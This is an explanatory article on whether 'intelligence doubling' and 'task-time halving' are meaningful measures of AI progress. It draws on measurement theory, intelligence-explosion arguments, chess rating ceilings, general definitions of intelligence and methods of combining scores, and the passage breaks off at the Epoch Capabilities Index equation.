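# Intelligence doubling and task-time halving as measures of AI progress

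## The two measures and where they came from

Intelligence doubling and task-time halving are two ways to measure the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Intelligence doubling is the claim that a single number for machine intelligence doubles at a fixed interval, often every two years. Task-time halving is the claim that the time a machine needs to do a given task to a given quality halves at a fixed interval. Both are modeled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Because the two claims concern different quantities, one can be true while the other is false.

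### The claims in symbols

Let I(t) be the intelligence of the best machine in year t, and T(t) the time that the best machine of that year takes over one named task. With a period of two years the claims are:

I(t + 2 years) = 2 · I(t)

T(t + 2 years) = T(t) / 2

After n periods I has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and T has shrunk by the same factor.

| Time elapsed | Periods | Factor | A task that took one hour at the start |
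|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 32 | about 1 minute 53 seconds |
| 20 years | 10 | 1,024 | 3.5 seconds |
| 50 years | 25 | about 33.5 million | about a tenth of a millisecond |

The last column is easy to understand, because anyone with a good enough clock could check it. It is much harder to say what it would mean for intelligence to grow by a factor of 33.5 million. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique of forecasts of runaway machine intelligence, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion. But when the claim is that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years, he thinks it fair to ask which notion of intelligence could make that claim both true and useful.

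"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order of values. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. T is a duration, so halving it makes sense. Intelligence doubling requires a ratio scale for I, and whether anyone has one is a separate question. The choice of scale matters because, as Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence by its logarithm.

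A claim of intelligence doubling also needs a rule for combining abilities, since a machine may improve at translation but not at planning. Task-time halving avoids that problem by measuring only one task. Extending it to AI in general requires a list of tasks, and the times for those tasks may fall at different rates. Some tasks will have no time T to halve, because the machine cannot do them however long it runs.

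In practice, a doubling time describes one measured series. The 2026 paper *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, for example, fits a regression to each of several AI metrics, using data that include NVIDIA's chip production, and derives from each slope a separate doubling time with a 95% confidence interval.

### When the two claims coincide

The two claims are equivalent if one defines intelligence as speed on a fixed task at fixed quality, I = 1/T. If T halves in two years, 1/T doubles, and vice versa. The definition has to be this narrow because, with two tasks, the equivalence fails unless both times fall by the same proportion. Suppose each task takes an hour, and after two years the first takes half an hour while the second still takes an hour. The average of the two speeds has risen by half, but a machine that does both tasks in turn is only a third faster, and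 neither figure is more correct than the other.

Some writers adopt a definition close to this one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) acknowledges that there are many measures of intelligence, then uses processor performance to measure AI and puts the doubling time at 18 months. Human intelligence enters the model as a level on the same scale. An error in that level by a factor of 100,000 moves the resulting date by less than 25 years, because each factor of ten takes only 3.3 doublings, or about five years. But the date is not valid if processor performance is the wrong measure of intelligence, because the 18-month doubling time would then describe only processors.

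There are good reasons to reject the definition. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that give identical outputs for identical inputs is more intelligent. He also imagines a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, where an optimal strategy exists and nobody can play more intelligently than that strategy. Faster computers could keep halving the time per move for decades without improving any moves, yet 1/T would double each time.

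Hutter's chess example shows how a formula can produce dramatic growth by itself. If perfect play has the value 1 and a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, there is no explosion. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), which ranks all programs in the same order, the same improvement goes to infinity. Taking the reciprocal of a time has a similar effect, because 1/T grows without limit as T falls towards zero by equal steps.

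Speed can also affect quality, however. Hutter notes that many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which give better results the more computation they receive. A chess program on a faster processor can examine more positions before its clock runs out and may choose a better move. A statement of task-time halving therefore has to hold the quality of the result fixed. Otherwise, the same hardware gain could shorten T, improve play in the same T, or do some of each.

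### The two-year period

The period of two years comes from the semiconductor industry. In April 1965, Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip makers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, published an article in *Electronics* magazine on the number of components that manufacturers could put on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated a doubling every 12 months and expected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) compared a 1975 memory chip with the roughly 65,000-fold increase, or sixteen doublings, implied by annual doubling since 1959. He then lowered the rate for the years ahead, partly because newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

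As WikiChip quotes him, Moore wrote only that by the end of the 1970s the pace "might approximate" one doubling in two years. He expected the trend to reach its limits around 1985, but it lasted far longer. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019), the count doubled roughly every 24 months over about forty years. The museum also discusses the figure of 18 months, which circulated widely in the industry but which Moore insisted he had never given.

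Moore's law described the number of components on a chip, but writers on AI have applied its form to other quantities and periods. In 1985, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. In Hutter's paper, computational resources double every year and a half, and in a 2010 paper by David Chalmers, processing speed doubles every two years. Over twenty years, these assumptions give improvements by factors of 32, about 10,300 and 1,024, respectively. A forecast that cites "Moore's law" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the quantity and the period.

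### Intelligence explosion and speed explosion

The idea that machine intelligence could grow explosively predates any estimate of its doubling time. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the argument in 1965, in a paragraph that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument requires only that each machine be better at design than the one before, and the paragraph gives no unit of intelligence or rate of growth.

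Twenty years later, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added rates in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that hardware halves in price about every four years, and that someone builds a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields, including computer science. Training the first machine is expensive, but copying its memory into a second is cheap. He estimated that within about ten years, ten thousand copies could match the whole community of computer scientists. Twice as many researchers would then be working on hardware, and its price would halve every two years instead of every four. As the community kept growing, the halving time would keep shrinking, until his equations gave an infinite value at a finite date. He took that infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point.

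Solomonoff's variables are computing power per dollar and the size of a research community, neither of which measures the intelligence of a single machine. He was uneasy about treating size as a measure of ability. In an afterthought to the essay, he wrote that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by n should raise its scientific productivity by a factor much greater than n, because the parts of one large machine communicate far better than separate people do. On that view, doubling the hardware more than doubles the useful work, so the hardware trend alone cannot determine the rate of progress.

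In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) separated speed from intelligence. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog's life. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was based on weak superhumanity, but that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would come. His own forecast still relied on speed, since he based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

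The philosopher David Chalmers gave the distinction the form that later writers use. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) credits the intelligence explosion to Good and the "speed explosion" to Solomonoff. In a speed explosion, human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. Chalmers quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so the whole series adds up to four years.

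Chalmers calls the two explosions logically independent, and he assumes for his own argument that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. That assumption rules out I = 1/T. He also describes how the two explosions might combine if each machine builds a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Intelligence would then take between seven and eight generations to double, by which time speed would have grown more than 128-fold. Tracking only speed would therefore badly overstate the growth in intelligence. The 10% figure makes sense only on a scale where ratios are meaningful, and Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

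In a footnote, he mentions a further possibility, a "population explosion" in the number of AI researchers. More machines can do more work even if each is no faster or cleverer than before. Yudkowsky cites a model of this kind by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human brains do the work of an economy. Output in the model doubles within months, even though no mind in it is smarter than an existing human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also bases its argument on total cognitive labour. It estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. The AI total can rise through more copies, faster copies or better ones.

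### A popular version from 2023

In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new Moore's law on social media, in which the amount of intelligence in the universe could double every 18 months. An AI scientist at Meta told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the statement was too vague and asked what "intelligence" referred to. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that the amount of hype around AI was what doubled every 18 months. The exact wording of these replies is uncertain because the fullest account of them is a translated post on a vendor's blog, LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law*.

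The Meta scientist's complaint is sound, and the word "amount" adds to the problem because Altman didn't say what unit he meant. Running twice as many copies of the same model would double the amount of intelligence if it is measured by total work, but might not change it if it is measured by how hard a problem the best system can solve.

A later statement by Altman is more definite and fits badly with a regular doubling. PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing* reports that he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Doubling the resources then only adds a constant to intelligence. Doubling the logarithm requires squaring the resources, so two doublings would take them from a million units to a trillion and then to a trillion trillion. The result also depends on the unit. Counting the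 same million units in thousands lowers the base-10 logarithm from 6 to 3, so "twice as intelligent" has no stable meaning.

In the same piece, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which means it halves every 3.6 months. This claim can at least be checked. Like task-time halving, it holds quality fixed and tracks one resource, though the resource is money rather than time.

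### A doubling of task length is a third quantity

Many current forecasts use the time horizon instead of these two measures. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. When it doubles, models can do tasks that take people twice as long. It does not measure how long the model itself takes. A model might move from one-hour to two-hour tasks and still spend ten minutes on each one-hour task.

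*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares how long machines and strong human solvers take on problems from Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming problems. For models without an agent scaffold (software that lets a model work in extended loops), the 50% horizon of the best model at each release doubled about every 75 days. The study also fitted an exponent b that relates machine time to human time across problems. It found b below 1, meaning that machine time grows more slowly than human time as problems get harder for people. If b were 0.5, for example, a problem that took people four times as long would take the machine only twice as long. The limited data on elaborate agent scaffolds suggested the opposite, that machine time grows faster than human time.

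Neither result measures how quickly machines get faster at a fixed problem. Reading the 75-day doubling as task-time halving would imply that a one-hour job takes a machine about four seconds after two years, which the horizon data do not support.

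## Whether "twice as intelligent" has a meaning

Measuring intelligence doubling requires a ratio scale, on which "twice" depends on the machines and not on how someone chose to number them. Measurement theory has a test for whether a scale qualifies. The test came out of an older dispute over whether psychologists could measure anything.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensations, such as how loud a sound seems, could be measured. In 1940 its 19 members still disagreed widely. One held that a law relating a sensation to its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought that the members disagreed mainly about the word "measurement". He counted any consistent rule for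 assigning numerals to things as measurement, and sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent.

| Scale | Permitted change | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above 0 | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Order, and ratios between differences |
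| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above 0 | Length, duration, counts | All of these, and ratios between values |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about lengths should not depend on which a person used. A statement is meaningful in this technical sense if every permitted change of scale leaves it as true or false as it was. In an example from Roberts (1985), quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, a man's claim to outweigh the elephant in the zoo is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. But whether a room is twice as warm as the air outside depends on the temperature scale. If the room is at 20 °C and the air outside is at 10 °C, the ratio is 2 in Celsius, 1.36 in Fahrenheit (68 °F and 50 °F) and 1.04 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero.

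Some claims about growth still make sense on an interval scale. If a temperature goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 °C, each rise is double the one before, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 degrees. A forecaster with an interval scale of intelligence could therefore say that the gains double every two years, but not that machines had become twice as intelligent, because that depends on where the scale's zero is.

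Ratios on the kelvin scale mean something because a theory of what temperature is supports them, and declaring a zero would not have been enough. Skow argues in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?* that one thing really can be three times as hot as another, but that the only strong reason to believe this comes from statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of large numbers of particles. The earlier theory, thermodynamics, gave only weak reasons.

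Intelligence tests have no such theory behind them. The makers of a classical IQ test convert each person's rank into a position on a bell curve, then set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A score of 140 is twice a score of 70, but if the makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of 2.6. The differences between scores are also partly conventional. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the makers fitted the scores to a bell curve, and another curve would have made the steps unequal. The fixed average also hides growth. Walsh notes that the slow rise in IQ over the last century, known as the Flynn effect, appears only when one removes this normalization.

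Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, though he said that they are meant to approximate interval scales and that their users need not define zero intelligence. Later theorists tried to state what must be true of an attribute before numbers can represent it in a given way. *Representational Measurement Theory*, which surveys fifty years of that work, rejects the view that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Michell (2020) argues against the representational theory, and he has long objected that psychologists presume the attributes they study are quantities. This disagreement has limited bearing on intelligence doubling, since neither side supplies a ratio scale of intelligence.

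A better procedure might yet put intelligence on a ratio scale. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal because it records only which mineral scratches which, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, other methods put hardness on a ratio scale. Stevens accepted a ratio scale of loudness, built by asking listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. A similar scale for intelligence would need judges who could tell when one machine is twice as intelligent as another and who agreed with each other.

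### Exponential growth and its logarithm

Walsh's objection to claims of exponential growth follows from the table of scales. Suppose that intelligence starts at I₀ and doubles every two years. Then:

I(t) = I₀ · 2^(t/2)

log₂ I(t) = log₂ I₀ + t/2

The first line grows exponentially and the second linearly, yet both rank every machine in the same order. If intelligence is only ordinal, there is no fact about which shape is right. If it is measured on a ratio scale, taking the logarithm is not a permitted change, so the shape of the growth is a fact. Walsh assumes for his own purposes that an "appropriate and reasonable scale" exists, without trying to settle which case applies.

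An ordinal scale only has to rank machines correctly, so we could give each machine that set a new record the score 2^(y/2), where y is the number of years since the first record. These scores rank the machines correctly and double every two years by construction, whether the improvements were tiny or enormous, so no one could learn from them alone what the next machine could do.

### Chess ratings as a worked case

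In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. Some readers replied that a straight line in chess ratings amounts to exponential growth in quality. Felten answered them in *Singularity Skepticism 3*.

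Chess uses the Elo system, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Player A's expected share of the points against player B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, for beginners and champions alike. Now replace each rating R with a strength s = 10^(R/400), which is one version of what Felten calls ExpElo. The prediction becomes:

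E = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Elo uses a difference and ExpElo uses a ratio, but they predict the same score for every pairing, so no result could ever favour one over the other. Felten put the historical growth at about 50 Elo points a year. At exactly that pace, the same history looks like this:

| Years | Gain in Elo | Strength relative to the start | Expected score against the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
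| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 | 99.98% |

The strength doubles with every 400 × log₁₀(2) points, or about 120, which takes 2.4 years at this pace. Even that doubling time depends on the choice of scale. Squaring every strength gives s = 10^(R/200), which predicts equally well if one takes the square root of the ratio first. The squared strength doubles every 60 points, or every 1.2 years. The 2.4 years is therefore a doubling time for the odds, and calling it a doubling time for chess skill requires a reason to equate skill with the odds.

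Felten argued that Elo is the natural measure. Chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide. This shows that equal Elo steps are convenient for grouping human players, but it's weak evidence about how much skill each step represents. One commenter objected that players can only be ranked, so any numbers assigned to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess.

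The quality of players' moves provides better evidence for Elo. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has engines check the moves of human players and compares their average error with their ratings. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), he reports linear fits with R² above 0.995, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Equal steps in Elo thus match equal steps in average error, which is not derived from wins and losses. This supports treating Elo as an interval scale, at least over the range of skill in his data.

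Felten's wider argument depends on the choice between Elo and ExpElo. He suggested that designing better machines may be like chess, with exponential improvements in the designer producing only linear improvements in its designs. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly. But chess supports that conclusion only if one measures playing strength in Elo, since in ExpElo it also grows exponentially. The year in which a program of a given strength appears is the same on either scale.

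### The ceiling on chess ratings

Felten also argued that growth would soon stop on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A player who makes a non-optimal move in 1% of positions and plays 50 moves a game errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she averages half a point in the half of her games without errors and at worst loses the rest, so she scores at least 25% of the points. A 25% score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 190 points, so perfect play would be rated less than 200 points above her.

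Felten took a ceiling of about 3,600 from Regan's research. He put Stockfish, then the best program on his graph, at about 3,400, and AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned by playing itself, at perhaps 3,500. The 100 points between AlphaZero and the ceiling amount to 0.83 of a doubling in the odds, or two years of growth. He expected progress to flatten within a few years.

This calculation probably mixes two rating lists. Regan assumed that a slightly randomized version of a champion program could score 10% to 15% against any opponent, which puts perfect play about 300 to 380 points above the champion. He added this to a Stockfish rating of 3,226 from TCEC, a championship for chess engines, to get 3,500 to 3,600. Felten's 3,400 is closer to the ratings on another list, CCRL, where several engines were rated above 3,400. In a reply to a reader, Regan used 3,326 for AlphaZero.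 By his figures, AlphaZero was 174 to 274 points below perfect play, which is 1.4 to 2.3 doublings, or three and a half to five and a half years.

Regan's estimate of the ceiling has since risen. The notes for his University at Buffalo seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), call a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. Regan finds it plausible that the best engines meet this standard if they have enough time and vary their play a little. If Stockfish 17 does, no player can ever be rated more than 200 points above it, which he takes to mean no higher than the 3,800s. He gives 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

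Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by extending his straight lines to the point of zero error. The estimates vary widely: data from classical tournaments in late 2024 gave 3,193, which is below the ratings engines already have, while fast online games gave more than 4,600. He attributes the problem to the engine analysis behind the data, which has a playing strength of about 3,100 to 3,200 itself, and warns that any estimate above 3,100 needs other evidence.

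Engines have kept improving, at least in their developers' own tests. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more. If both gains counted in full on Regan's scale, about 110 points would remain below his upper limit, again a little less than one doubling.

Ratings above 3,600 do not by themselves refute the older ceiling, because each list has its own pool of players and its own starting point. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 in Fischer random chess and 3,829 in Chess324, two variants that rearrange the starting pieces. For ordinary chess at fast time limits, a mirrored copy of a CCRL (2026) list rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792. The top ten engines on that list drew between 75% and 90% of their games, as one would expect near a ceiling if perfect play leads to a draw.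 Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit near 4,000, arguing that a strong enough player can always steer a game to a draw, but he does not derive the figure.

### Odds of winning as a ratio scale

The strength s in the Bradley-Terry model is a good candidate for a true ratio scale. In this statistical model of paired comparisons, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player of strength zero would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of beating any opponent. The model implies that if A has odds of 2 to 1 of beating B, and B has the same odds of beating C, then A has odds of 4 to 1 of beating C. This can fail in practice. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

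When the model does fit, "twice as strong" has a definite meaning, but it describes only the odds of winning. AlphaZero learned both chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by the same method. *Truth From Zero?* puts it more than 1,500 points above the best humans at shogi and less than 700 above them at chess. As odds, those leads are more than 5,600 to 1 and less than 56 to 1. Regan attributes the difference to how often chess games end in draws, so the rules of a game can change measured superiority a hundredfold.

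The ratio also depends on how draws are counted. AlphaZero won 28 games of its match with Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. With draws counted as half a point each, its odds were 64 to 36, or 1.8 to 1, but they would be infinite if only decisive games counted. Similarly, Stockfish 19's 44-point Elo gain raises the odds by less than a third, yet it won more than three times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 18 as it lost.

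Perfect play also has no single rating. Peter Gerdes, a reader of Regan's post, pointed out that a player who never errs can still choose among several perfect moves. One such player might set traps for weaker opponents while another plays quietly towards a draw, and the first would earn the higher rating. Regan responded by avoiding the notion of a perfect player and asking only what a strong engine could score against any strategy.

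### Two general definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent by the reward it can earn across all computable environments, where an environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more.

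The formula gives a score of zero to an agent that never earns any reward. It also has a maximum score, because no reward total exceeds 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. An agent with more than half of the maximum score therefore cannot double it. One that starts at 1% of the maximum has room for fewer than seven doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling every two years. Intelligence doubling implies a 33.5-million-fold increase over fifty years, which would be possible only for an agent that began below one 33.5-millionth of the maximum.

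The ratios also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Suppose there are only two environments, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A earns 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, and agent B earns 0.8 in both. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so B is twice as intelligent as A. If another language gave the second environment the shorter description and swapped the weights, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.6, and B would be only a third more intelligent. No program can compute K for every environment, so the score cannot be computed exactly.

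François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all, because a developer can buy skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, and leaving out some weights and averages, his formula is:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

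Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the system's training. Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning.

Efficiency lends itself to ratios, since a student who needs half as many examples as another arguably learns twice as efficiently. Under the formula, however, halving the experience doubles the score only for a system with no relevant priors. If priors count for 0.2 and experience for 0.6, halving the experience lowers the denominator from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the score by a factor of 1.6. The full definition also averages over a chosen range of tasks, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it, so two evaluators can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the ratio. The score could also double without any change in the final level of skill, if the system reached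 that level with less data.

### Counting errors

When Felten conceded a point about chess, he named error rates as a case where the natural measure is clear. The share of wrong answers has a true zero, and a system that makes 5 errors in 100 answers makes half as many as one that makes 10. But the same improvement, from 90% to 95% correct, raises the number of right answers by less than 6% and slightly more than doubles the odds of being right, from 9:1 to 19:1.

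The figure that matters depends on the use. If a job needs ten steps in a row, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the whole job succeeds 35% of the time. If each step has a 95% chance, the job succeeds 60% of the time. For a job of a hundred steps, the same improvement multiplies the chance of success by more than 200, though the chance is below 1% in both cases.

The test also affects the ratio. Suppose one system gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and another gets 5 wrong. If the test had five more questions with faulty answer keys, which both systems fail, the errors would be 15 and 10, and the better system would no longer make half as many. Adding easy questions that both get right doesn't change the ratio of errors but brings the percentages of correct answers closer together.

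In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten calculates how much value a lower error rate adds. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, a decision made at error rate e is worth R − e(R − W) on average. He assumes that the human error rate stays fixed while the machine's falls exponentially, and that people do the work until the machine overtakes them, so the machine adds nothing before then. The value then rises sharply and levels off towards R, because each halving of the errors adds half as much as the one before. If people err 8% of the time and wrong answers are worth nothing, the first three halvings after the machine matches them add 4%, 2% and 1% of R. A steady exponential fall in errors therefore produces a rise in value that looks almost like a single step. Felten grants that the true benefit is probably larger, for instance because doing one task better may help with others.

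### Choosing a scale for its usefulness

One reply to these difficulties is that a scale is justified if it gives useful results. Stevens allowed something similar for averages on ordinal scales. Strictly, he wrote, psychologists should not compute them, but the practice has a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. An AI forecaster could similarly adopt whatever score has followed the steadiest trend or best predicted results on new tests.

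Comparing how well scales predict results narrows the choice between them, but not always to a single scale. Elo and ExpElo predict every game equally well, yet the history of computer chess is a series of doublings only on ExpElo. A simple relation to some other quantity could favour one scale over the other. For example, Regan's error per move falls linearly as Elo rises, but its relation to ExpElo is not linear. The same difficulty affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and the decision whether to read time horizons on a logarithmic scale.

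Systems can also be compared by what people would pay for them. If a firm would pay $200 a month for one system and $100 for another, the ratio is 2 in every currency, and most people care more about economic effects than about test scores. But a system's price can halve because a competitor has released a cheaper one, even though the system itself has not changed. A doubling in economic value is therefore meaningful and often important, but it depends on the market as well as the system.

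### From test answers to capability, and the example of the thermometer

Even a test with a ratio scale would measure only success at answering its questions. The Bradley-Terry model could provide such a scale by treating each question as an opponent and each right answer as a win. On a suitable set of questions, it would give every system a strength with a true zero. A system that answers 80% of mathematics questions correctly would have odds of 4 to 1, four times those of a system that answers 50% correctly. This would not show that the first system is four times as good at mathematics, which includes finding problems worth solving and noticing gaps in proofs.

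Test scores can be used to rank systems by ability even if the connection is loose, since a system that does better on a broad test is probably better at mathematics. A claim about ratios, such as "twice as intelligent", requires scores and ability to move together almost exactly. For example, the number of words a person knows has a true zero and a clear unit, and people who know more words tend to be better with language. But going from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves a person's command of a language much more than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

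Temperature was once in a similar position. People could roughly tell hotter from colder, and they had instruments whose readings rose with temperature. Each instrument worked over a limited range, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people wanted to measure. The liquids also expand at slightly uneven rates, so mercury and alcohol thermometers that are set to match at fixed points differ a little between those points. Scientists improved their instruments and their theory, each with the help of the other, until they had a quantity that did not depend on any particular liquid. Regan's chess data resemble an early stage of this process, because his two measures agree closely over the middle range but differ greatly when he extends them towards perfect play.

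AI researchers have some advantages over the early thermometer makers and over psychologists who test people. They can run the same system thousands of times, reset it between trials and remove parts of it to see what changes. But thermometer scales were only slightly distorted relative to one another, whereas AI progress follows a straight line on some measures and an exponential on others. There are also few fixed points, like the freezing and boiling of water, for checking these measures. And unlike water and thermometers, AI systems and their tests change in response to each other, because developers train their systems with the current tests in view and test makers write new questions to suit the latest systems.

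## Combining many abilities into one score

Suppose that coding and writing ability can both be measured on ratio scales, and that a system starts with a score of 1 on each. If its coding score quadruples while its writing score stays the same, its overall improvement depends on the rule for combining the two scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (4 + 1) / 2 | 2.5 times |
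| Geometric mean | √(4 × 1) | 2 times |
| Weaker ability | the smaller of 4 and 1 | 1 time (none) |

The rules differ in how far one ability can make up for another. With the arithmetic mean, one more unit of coding offsets one less unit of writing, so a system with 5 units of coding and none of writing scores as high as one with 4 units of coding and 1 of writing. That suits a user who gives the system only the work it does well. With the geometric mean, doubling one ability offsets halving the other, and a zero in either makes the score zero. If the score is just the weaker ability, no amount of coding makes up for bad writing, as in a job where every program must come with a manual that customers can follow.

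These rules are special cases of one formula, which economists use to describe how inputs replace one another in production. For abilities a and b, with a weight w on a:

M = (w · aᵖ + (1 − w) · bᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the weaker ability as p approaches negative infinity. Values in between give intermediate rules. With equal weights and p = −1, the system in the example has improved by a factor of 1.6.

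The weights matter as much as the rule for combining scores. Suppose the coding score doubles every year and the writing score never improves. A geometric mean with weight w on coding then doubles every 1/w years. That is 15 months if coding counts for 80%, two years if it counts for half, and five years if it counts for 20%. Equal weights give the two-year doubling time in many intelligence-doubling claims, although neither ability doubles every two years.

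The arithmetic mean has no fixed doubling time. With equal weights, the score grows by a factor of 2.5 in the first two years, 3.4 in the next two and 3.8 in the two after that, because coding makes up more and more of the total. The arithmetic mean also depends on the units. Measuring coding in units a tenth the size, so that it started at 10, would raise the growth factor for the first two years from 2.5 to 3.7, while the geometric mean would still grow by a factor of 2.

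The rule for combining scores can account for part of an index's growth. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) combines results from 8,858 pairings of a machine-learning task with a dataset, much as a stock index combines share prices. The index doubles about every 2.5 to 3 years, whereas the number of papers and patents in the field doubles every ten years. It rises when a system sets a new record, with more weight on tasks that have attracted more contributions, and when researchers introduce a new benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Most of the individual scores have a maximum, but the index can grow without limit because it keeps adding tests. Part of each doubling therefore reflects how many tests researchers have written.

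### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score without anyone setting weights by hand. Its publisher, Epoch AI, is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI with this equation:

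score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

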